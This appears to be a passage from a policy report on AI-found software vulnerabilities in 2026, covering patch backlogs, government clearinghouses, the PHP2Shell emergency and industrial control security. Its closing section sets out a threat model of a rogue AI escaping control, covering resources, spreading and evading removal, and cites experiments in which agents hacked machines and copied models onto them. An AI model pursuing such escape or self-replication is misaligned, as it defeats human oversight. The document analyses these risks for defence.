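Anthropic tested the restrictions with 50 attempts at a complicated attack. The restrictions stopped 46 attempts at the Defense level but none at the Red Team level, where the model succeeded 34 times, as often as it did with no safeguards. So at the Red Team level, protection against this kind of misuse depends mainly on whom Anthropic admits and how well it monitors them. By the time the small water utility could apply, GLM-5.3 had been available to attackers for more than a month.

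### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic also used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. On 22 May, Anthropic published the results so far:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reported a possible flaw | 23,019 |
| The model rated it high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked the flaw and its rating | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| Anthropic reported a high or critical flaw to maintainers | 530 |
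| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

The numbers fall mostly because people had not yet checked or reported the flaws, not because the model was wrong. About 91% of the flaws people checked were real, but another 4,450 that the model rated as serious had not been checked. Anthropic had also confirmed 827 other serious flaws but not yet reported them.

The last two rows do not follow directly from the ones above because the 530 flaws include 175 whose severity only the model had judged. Some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a human check. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 less than seven weeks after the project's launch, well within the usual 90 days.

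The proportion patched was lower when less serious flaws were included. On the same day, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*.

### What partners found in their own software

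These figures exclude what the partners found themselves. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the better model may not explain the whole increase.

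Business customers using a different Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster than open-source projects largely because companies can repair their own code without having to persuade a busy volunteer to read a report. The customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so many organisations could have started repairs without special access.

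Anthropic later surveyed its partners and reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. Todd points out that only some of the partners took part, and that fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The largest published figure about Glasswing therefore measures only how many flaws the partners found.

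### How many flaws did maintainers fix?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the open-source part of the project since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he analysed Anthropic's figures for 2 November. By then, the number of candidate flaws had grown to 37,966, and Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. The ledger gives a digital fingerprint of each flaw so that outsiders can later confirm that its description has not changed.

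The ledger has 5,276 entries after removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes these as real and unique, but "real" is too strong because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed.

However, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws on its dashboard for the same date. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains the difference. The larger number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Garrity used the smaller number, which covers only the entries with the status "fixed" in the ledger. The share fixed depends heavily on which numbers one uses:

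| Fixed flaws | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 | 5,276 ledger entries left after the subtraction | 4% |
| 629 | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12% |

(Poireault gives the first share as less than 0.5%, which is slightly too low.) The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers responded, since they cannot fix a flaw nobody has told them about. The third row is better for judging the whole process, from finding a flaw to releasing a patch.

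Garrity also noted that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates but only 15 fixes since early September. This comparison is less damning than it looks because it uses the smaller count and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. Garrity had observed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the ledger went more than three months without an update after its launch in May.

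By Anthropic's own count, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November. The number of unpatched reported flaws still tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because maintainers were patching faster than before but not as fast as new reports arrived.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that the company has listed twice, usually because two of its own findings turned out to be the same bug. Garrity seems to have misunderstood this, because he took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat waiting. Still, duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the headline number of 37,966 candidates probably includes many more of them.

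The public figures leave out repairs that partners make in their own code. The dashboard covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic handles, and Cornelißen notes that Microsoft and Cisco, for example, can patch their own products without those fixes appearing there. Even Mozilla's published repairs are mostly missing from the count. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws by May, when the dashboard showed only 97 patches for all open-source projects. The total number of flaws fixed through Glasswing is therefore much higher than 217, but nobody outside the project can calculate it until the partners publish their numbers.

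### Was it mostly marketing?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wanted people to trust numbers they could not check.

He is partly right about the secrecy. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, because publishing them would help attackers. But publishing the number of flaws each partner has fixed would help attackers very little. His claim about the model is harder to accept, because Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at some tasks in AISI's simulated attacks. It could still have been no better than its rivals at finding flaws in a particular program.

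Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug.

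Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Three other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, which he acknowledged left fewer easy flaws for Mythos to find. curl is also one of the most thoroughly tested programs, so the model might do much better on the neglected software in a pump controller. Stenberg considers AI tools in general far better than older code analysers, and he warns that projects that do not use them are leaving flaws for attackers to find.

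A second test came in November, after curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it. The first delivery contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg gives the curl team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

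In the last case, following the model's advice would have created the vulnerability it was warning about.

Anthropic's 94% rate of real findings conflicts less with these results than it may appear. Outside security firms calculate that rate from the 6,376 findings they have checked, about a sixth of all candidates, and they count flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only five described a security problem by the curl team's standards, which it had recently raised. The model also tends to exaggerate severity. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

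Averages like these can hide an important discovery. A researcher at Anthropic used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. If somebody uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already released, and might then run its own code on that person's machine. The curl team rated the flaw high rather than critical because the attack needs very unusual conditions. Still, fixing it may have protected users more than the 45 later reports combined.

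### The shortage of people

Anthropic says the number of patches is low because people cannot check the model's findings fast enough. In October, it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to Poireault. Some confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

Anthropic's figures support this explanation, but the company responded by moving much of the checking to maintainers. By November, it had sent them 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly, and some maintainers had asked for everything at once. The curl team had to sort through 45 long reports itself, and Stenberg said he might reconsider taking part if later ones were as trivial.

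By then, curl's main maintainers were already overloaded with reports from many researchers. On 26 October, the project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that volunteers could help. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers a little more time to use those flaws before a fix is out. A large number of accurate reports can therefore make users slightly less safe for a while, though otherwise nobody might deal with the reports at all.

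More checking before a report goes out may help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI service that verifies every flaw and sends maintainers a way to reproduce it. He says it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The comparison is not entirely fair, since an average of eight reports per project is easier to handle than 45 sent to a popular project in one morning.

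### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic has a commercial interest in Glasswing. Once the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists lower prices for a newer model, starting at $8 and $40, and describes the company's verification programme, through which security teams apply to use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

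Restricting the model also made it more desirable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic expanded the programme in June, shortly after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026). The programme was good publicity at that moment because it showed the model to be both dangerous and useful.

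None of this makes the numbers false. Anthropic itself published the embarrassing figure of 75 patches and disclosed that maintainers had asked it to slow down. VulnCheck also has an interest, since it sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen notes, ended its critical article with an advertisement for its own products. The best remedy would be for Glasswing's partners to publish how many flaws they found, how many they fixed and how long it took.

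### What OpenAI and Google did differently

OpenAI started earlier and admitted more people. It announced its programme in February (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), and individuals could join by passing an automated identity check. In April, the company began expanding the programme to thousands of security professionals and hundreds of teams, Tarre reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026).

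Members at the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer security tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the model can analyse a program without its source code. This would be useful for an old pump controller whose manufacturer has closed. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a stronger model.

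Google at first used its specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, on its own code. In Google's own test on V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, the model found 55 confirmed issues. The ordinary version found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. The gain from 47 to 55 is useful but modest. TechRepublic also reports that Google had not published how often the model raised false alarms or how many of its patches programmers accepted.

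On 2 September, Google opened a newer version to outsiders through its Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). The partners use the model inside CodeMender, a tool that finds a flaw, writes a patch and tests it. Flynn said the purpose was to give defenders an "adaptation window", much like Toner's adaptation buffer. By Toner's measure, though, the release of GLM-5.3 had already closed that window for models of this strength.

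| Programme | Who can join | What members may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, until October | About 200 organisations that Anthropic selected | Search their own and open-source software for flaws, and run test attacks on their own systems |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and teams who verify that they are defenders | Security work that ordinary models may refuse, with more allowed at higher levels |
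| Google's Fairwind Program | Governments, infrastructure operators, large technology companies and security firms | Find and repair flaws, simulate authorised attacks and study malicious software |

Google checks the background of each organisation and requires it to track which employees use the model, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Members may not share or resell access. OpenAI's identity checks let in many more people, including researchers who work alone, but they also give criminals more chances to get through. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's, which limited access to a small group. The companies have not reported comparable results, so it is still unclear which approach led to more repairs.

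### Did fewer attacks succeed?

Defenders get a head start so that fewer attacks succeed, but the published results do not measure whether that happened. The closest evidence is about which flaws attackers have used. By November, Garrity had identified 442 published vulnerabilities that credited Anthropic, and he knew of attacks using only two of them. Those two were in Ghost, a program for running websites, and Rejetto, a file-sharing server.

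Garrity considers this evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. VulnCheck found attacks using 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, which Todd says is about the usual rate for all vulnerabilities. Attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from, so they ignore most flaws, fixed or not. Neither figure measures how many attacks would have happened without Glasswing.

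Comparing break-ins at Glasswing partners with those at similar organisations that did not get the model could understate how much the programme helped. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would be especially damaging to attack, so partners might suffer more break-ins than the others even if the programme helped them a great deal.

Testing the software would be easier. Researchers could give GLM-5.3 the same amount of computing power to attack two versions of a program such as Firefox, one from before Glasswing and one from August. If the model built ten working attacks against the old version and two against the new one, the repairs would have made the program much harder for that model to attack. To separate the effect of Mythos from that of ordinary maintenance, the researchers would also need to test similar programs whose developers had not used it. The result would apply only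 to users who had installed the newer version.

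## Can flaws be repaired as fast as AI finds them?

Open-source maintainers fixed the flaws that Project Glasswing reported faster as 2026 went on, yet the number of unpatched flaws tripled. A backlog grows whenever work arrives faster than people finish it. If 100 reports arrive each week and maintainers can handle 90, the backlog grows by 10 a week, or 520 a year.

Software repair has several queues because people have to check each report, write a fix and then install it. Suppose a company makes control software for utilities (all the rates here are invented). An AI scanner sends it 100 reports a week, 80% of which describe real flaws. Each week its staff can check 50 reports, its developers can fix 25 flaws, and its customers can install 20 fixes. The table shows the state of each queue after 26 weeks, and how it changes if one of these rates doubles.

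| | Unchecked reports | Confirmed flaws without a fix | Fixes waiting for installation | Fixes installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as above | 1,300 | 390 | 130 | 520 |
| Scanner sends twice as many reports | 3,900 | 390 | 130 | 520 |
| Staff can check twice as many | 0 | 1,430 | 130 | 520 |
| Developers can fix twice as many | 1,300 | 0 | 520 | 520 |
| Customers can install twice as many | 1,300 | 390 | 0 | 650 |

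As long as installation is the slowest step, a better scanner, more checking or faster fixing protects no additional customers. Faster installation helps a little, until the developers' fixing speed becomes the limit. If the company doubled its rates of checking and fixing, and its customers doubled their rate of installation, installed fixes would double to 1,040.

The most worrying flaws are those with a published fix that customers haven't installed, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment showed how cheaply an AI model can turn such a fix into an attack. In the example, developers who work twice as fast leave customers exposed to 520 publicly known flaws instead of 130. Developers should still publish the fixes, because attackers may find the flaws anyway and careful customers will install the fixes at once. But anyone who funds faster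 fixing should also fund installation.

A flaw can also leak while its report is waiting to be checked. If staff take reports in order, one that joins the queue in week 26 waits another 26 weeks, about twice the usual 90 days of secrecy. Staff should therefore check the most dangerous flaws first. If only 15 reports a week describe dangerous flaws and staff can pick these out, the company can get every one of them fixed and the fixes installed at the original rates. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August 2026. But somebody has to look at a report to know how dangerous the flaw is, and AI models tend to exaggerate the danger.

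Even when nothing leaks, attackers often have a working attack on a flaw, called an exploit, before a patch exists. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, Cybersecurity Dive reported in August.

### The government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security, which also encourages companies to show the government new models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was to keep different teams from scanning the same software, confirm that flaws were real, and decide which patches should go out first. The White House launched it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle.

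Gold Eagle belongs to the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The administration did not say at the launch which agency would manage it day to day, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted. A month later, CISA said it was helping to run Gold Eagle.

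The reports go through VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 for people who need to discuss a flaw privately. Suppose a researcher's AI finds a flaw in a pump controller:

1. The researcher submits a report. Cybersecurity Dive wrote at the launch that anyone could do this through VINCE.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw looks real and whether somebody has already reported it. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, describes this as help with the first stage of triage.
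3. If the report meets CISA's standards, it becomes a case in VINCE, where the researcher, the manufacturer and a case manager can work on it together.
4. The manufacturer writes a patch. A White House official told The Record that government and industry engineers would help to rank and fix flaws.
5. CISA or the manufacturer tells customers about the patch, and they install it.

Two months after the launch, CISA replaced the platform with VINCE-NT, a version it manages itself and that automates more of the work of publishing warnings, according to Poireault (2026) in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use the new version, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to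 prioritization approach* that CISA also stopped publishing its weekly list of new flaws in September to concentrate on helping companies decide which reports matter.

Gold Eagle cannot force researchers to report flaws to it or manufacturers to act on the reports. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to make repairs, but its orders generally do not cover private companies. In August, CISA ordered agencies to fix even flaws missing from the CVE list, the standard public catalogue, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research.

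The clearinghouse therefore depends on companies' willingness to share, and many worry about lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The White House official told The Record that without its renewal Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, Congress has since extended the protections only until 11 December 2026, while banks and utilities want them to last until 2035. Companies deciding whether to join cannot be sure the law will still protect them when the current extension ends.

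There seems to be no public count of the flaws Gold Eagle has helped fix. The White House (2026) said at the launch that it had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the government should record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

### What the sceptics said

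Moussouris was one of several experts who doubted in August that Gold Eagle could do most of its job. Researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like, she said, so the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scans only among its own members. She also thought the Carnegie Mellon group behind VINCE had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months before anyone read them. In that case, Gold Eagle would add another queue in front of the existing ones.

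A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target, because a criminal who broke into it would learn about flaws in many software projects at once. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still working out how to pass on details of the flaws without leaking them, according to The Record.

Some critics saw no need for the programme. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said private groups were already doing the work well. The Linux Foundation has a similar programme called Akrites, the software security company Chainguard has Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell. Stamos noted that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and said the government should rehire the agency's staff instead of starting again at the Treasury. One reason for choosing the Treasury was that large banks were among the first companies to use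 Mythos. But Moussouris said researchers and software maintainers have trusted the Carnegie Mellon group for decades and already work with CISA, while the Treasury has no such relationships with them.

Stamos is probably right that restaffing CISA would be better, though slower. The critics' doubts are strongest for scanning and checking, which private companies can do themselves. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, thought companies had already become much better at separating Mythos's real findings from its mistakes.

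Installation is different because government agencies know which industries foreign hackers are interested in, and can tell a utility which of its 50 outstanding patches to install this week. They can also publicise a patch that a user writes for an old version the original developers no longer support. Lorenc, whose company runs one of the rival programmes, called this "a really important role for the government". In the invented example, improving installation was the only single change that protected more customers.

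Even that assumes the recipients can act on the advice. Moussouris's firm, Luta Security, argued in *Gold Eagle* that most private organisations, and the government itself, still lack basic procedures for handling flaws.

### Letting AI write the patch

If people limit how fast flaws are repaired, an AI that both finds and repairs them might remove that limit. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this idea before the current generation of models existed, through its AI Cyber Challenge. It organised the two-year contest with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, and held the final in August 2025.

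Seven teams built systems that had to work without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs and gave the systems 54 million lines of code to search. A system scored points by supplying an input that triggered a flaw, or a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working. Quick and accurate answers earned more points. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

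DARPA announced that the systems had together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for these. The average task cost about $152, but not every task ended in a repair, so the cost per repaired flaw is harder to know. Even if each repair took five tasks, it would cost $760, which is less than a day's pay for one of the $100-an-hour staff in the earlier example of 1,000 utilities.

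This was an impressive result for 2025, but the contest covered only part of the process of fixing a flaw. A patch counted once it passed the organisers' tests. Outside the contest, a maintainer has to read the patch and decide whether to trust it, and then thousands of users have to install it.

By 2026, companies were offering tools such as Google's CodeMender that do what the contest systems did. A company can use one on its own code without outside approval. When an outside maintainer has to approve the patches, automation can move the backlog from the developers who write repairs to the maintainers who review them. Skipping the review would be risky, as the curl team found when one of the AI's suggestions would have created the vulnerability it described.

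AI can also rewrite an entire program in a memory-safe language, so that a whole class of flaws no longer has to be found and repaired. This used to be too expensive for most large programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, so Sumner had reason to present the model favorably. GitHub did something similar with the software behind its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports that the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. He put the AI bill at $120,000, or about 15 cents a line, and estimated that a whole team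 would once have needed a year or two.

Conditions were good for a rewrite because the engineers had the source code, knew what the program was supposed to do, and could restore the old version if the new one failed. A company with the same advantages and a lot of old C code now has little excuse for not rewriting it. The buyer of a 20-year-old pump controller usually has none of these advantages.

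### The PHP emergency

PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, needed urgent repairs in October 2026. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models to audit it had found two critical flaws and reported them privately, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). By sending a web server a specially made request, an attacker could run code on it without logging in, then steal the site's data, change its pages or leave a way back in. The flaws affected every version from 5.4, released in 2012, to the latest.

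Both flaws were memory errors, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). In one, PHP corrupted its own memory when it ran out of space. In the other, PHP used memory it had already released, an error Rust is designed to prevent.

Word got out before the patch did. OffSeq, a security company, keeps decoy servers online to record what attackers try, as does Amazon. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected Amazon's findings and other early reports. Together they give the following sequence, in universal time:

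| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Somebody tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy |
| 20, at 21:57 | A request that looks like an attack reaches an OffSeq decoy |
| 21, at 14:00 | PHP's scheduled time for releasing the fixes |
| 21, at 16:21 | Attackers begin trying a second method on OffSeq's decoys |
| 29 | Deadline for federal agencies to repair their servers |

Attackers therefore knew about the flaws at least four days before anyone could install a fix. They may have learned of them from the leak, or someone may have found them independently, perhaps also with AI. Either way, the usual 90 days of secrecy would have been far too long.

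Website owners could do little while they waited. As a stopgap, they could block the type of request that browsers use to upload files, but this also stopped ordinary visitors from uploading anything. PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard warned that patching was the only real protection. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites for a time.

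*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the patch set off a worldwide rush to install it, but not everyone could. PHP's developers released new versions for the four most recent series, and OffSeq lists source-code fixes for three older ones. A site still running a version from 2012 would have had to move to a newer one, which can break the site.

CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patch, to fix the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). On 23 October, during the emergency, DiMolfetta reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped lead CISA's work on software flaws, was leaving the agency after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

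The feared mass attacks did not come in the first days. By 26 October, attackers had broken into servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of large-scale attacks. OffSeq recorded attempts from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours. By December, people in the industry were asking whether they had overreacted.

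The BBC probably did not overreact when it limited access to its site. It knew that attackers might be able to break into most of the web through a flaw it could not yet fix, and a few hours of reduced service was minor compared with that risk. The quiet week afterwards is weak evidence that the danger was small, because the most attractive targets were also the quickest to patch. Comparing how often attackers broke into patched and unpatched sites over the following months would give better evidence.

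The episode is fairly encouraging for defenders of the web. AI found flaws that people had missed for up to 14 years, maintainers repaired them, and the largest sites knew what to do. But getting two patches installed quickly took the attention of much of the industry, and nobody could do this every week. While a web administrator deals with one emergency, the rest of the backlog waits. Patching is also harder for a water system, which can't close for an afternoon as a news site can.

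### Why industrial equipment is harder to repair

Industrial control equipment often stays in service for 20 years or more, because the pump or turbine it runs lasts that long and replacing the controller brings no obvious benefit. A controller installed in 2006 may have too little memory for modern encryption, and its designers assumed that only trusted people would connect to it. Many controllers use Modbus, a communication method from 1979 that in its original form has no passwords. An attacker who reaches such a controller can open a valve by sending an ordinary command, without exploiting a flaw.

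Installing a patch usually means restarting the device, which may require stopping the process. Some plants plan such stops a year or more apart. If a plant can install patches only during a yearly shutdown, a patch released on a random day waits six months on average, longer than the four-month adaptation buffer of 2026. Because a mistake could damage machinery or hurt somebody, the operator also has to test the patch first, preferably on a spare controller, which small utilities rarely have.

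Some manufacturers have gone out of business or stopped supporting their old products, and the source code may be lost. An AI model can sometimes find a flaw and propose a fix without the source code, but many newer devices accept only software digitally signed by the manufacturer. This requirement helps protect devices from attackers, but it also prevents others from installing a fix. On an older device that accepts unsigned software, an unofficial patch could still invalidate a safety certificate or an insurance policy.

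Gold Eagle can help with only some of this. Claroty, which sells security for industrial and medical equipment, expects Gold Eagle's coordination to benefit operators of physical systems. Early warning about a flaw is useful to a utility even if no patch will ever come, as long as the warning includes another step the utility can take.

### Protection that needs no patch

Network separation is usually the most useful alternative. The utility puts its controllers on their own network, with no direct route to the internet or to the office computers. Traffic between the control and office networks has to pass through one guarded machine, where staff need a second proof of identity as well as a password. An attacker who takes over the billing computer still has to get past that machine. In the Monterrey intrusion, the AI found the server that linked the two networks but could not guess its password.

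This can be better than working through the backlog. Suppose a utility has 40 devices with three unpatched flaws each, and can install ten patches a year. Clearing the backlog would take 12 years, even if nobody found another flaw. But if outsiders can reach only five of the devices, the utility could disconnect those five from the internet in a week or two. All 120 flaws would remain, but an attacker on the internet could no longer reach any of them directly.

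Utilities that need to see their readings from outside can install a one-way gateway. A light source on one side sends data to a detector on the other, and there is no equipment for sending anything back, so no software can reverse the flow. But engineers can no longer fix problems from home, and a small utility may not have anyone to send to the site.

Another option is virtual patching, which means putting a filter in front of a vulnerable device to block the message that triggers the flaw. The utility can install the filter without stopping the pump, so it suits equipment that can be patched only during a yearly shutdown. The filter works only against flaws that somebody has already described, and an attacker may find another way to trigger the same flaw.

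Physical limits protect against attacks that nobody foresaw. A float switch wired directly to a pump can cut the power when the tank is full, whatever command the controller sends. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high. Engineers fitted such devices long before anybody worried about hackers, because controllers also fail by accident. These devices must stay independent of the control network to be useful, so replacing a mechanical switch with a cheaper one that reports to the same controller would make the plant easier to attack.

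Separation tends to erode over time. A contractor adds a modem to save himself a drive, or somebody plugs in a laptop to update a screen. A utility therefore has to check its network regularly, which costs less than replacing every controller. Even well-maintained separation does not stop every attack. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached the controllers of Iranian uranium centrifuges on removable drives, although the plant had no connection to the internet.

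Executive Order 14409 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and services, including frontier models where appropriate. California announced a programme in August that includes strengthening its critical infrastructure networks, according to Wiley Rein. For a utility with six employees, the most useful help might be a technician who spends two days finding the forgotten modems, changing the factory passwords and testing the float switches. A frontier model could then help with any remaining problems.

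## Would these preparations work against an autonomous AI?

A patched server resists an autonomous AI as well as it resists a criminal using the same flaw, but most of the programmes described so far began as responses to human attackers. Toner's case for adaptation also began there, and she does not extend it to AI takeover. Her objection to lasting restrictions is also somewhat weaker here. Such restrictions fail against criminals because existing AI abilities get cheaper every year, but the first systems able to escape human control will probably be new ones that only a few companies can build.

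The preparations may still be useful, because an AI acting alone has to run on somebody's machines, and the owners can make it harder for the AI to run there.

### What would an AI need to survive on its own?

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, drew up an early list of an autonomous AI's abilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes an AI that can earn money, use it to buy computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and notice when a plan is failing and try another. The list leaves out stealing the model's weights from its developer, because someone else might already have leaked them. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR described "rogue replication" in 2024 as the danger from agents that gather resources and avoid shutdown.

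| What the AI needs | What would hinder it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with powerful chips | Identity checks on customers who rent chips, better security on servers that contain them | Cloud companies, universities, businesses with their own chips |
| Money | Checks on new accounts and unusual payments | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Ways to spread | Patches, strong passwords, separated networks | The owner of every machine it could reach |
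| Survival when people try to remove it | Shared warnings, rehearsed shutdowns, clean backups | Security firms, cloud companies, governments in several countries |

The six-person water utility can help with only a little of this. Its pump controllers cannot run a large AI model, so an escaped AI could damage the utility but would have to run elsewhere. How far the AI spreads depends on the security of servers with graphics chips, which mostly belong to other people. A government that protects only hospitals and utilities would limit the harm from a spreading AI but would not slow the spread much. Bernardi and colleagues include both kinds of work in their framework, since people can limit an AI's access to the resources it needs or to the equipment it would act through.

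A closed model would also have to copy its weights out of its developer's data centre or build a substitute before it could run elsewhere, and the strongest models may need specialised hardware. Getting the weights isn't an obstacle for an open-weight model, because anyone can download them.

### How far have models got?

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could both break into a machine and copy a model onto it. They put the agent on one machine, gave it the address of a deliberately vulnerable second machine, and told it to break in and set up a working AI model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. Agents running on closed models could not access their own weights, so they copied an open-weight model instead.

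| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

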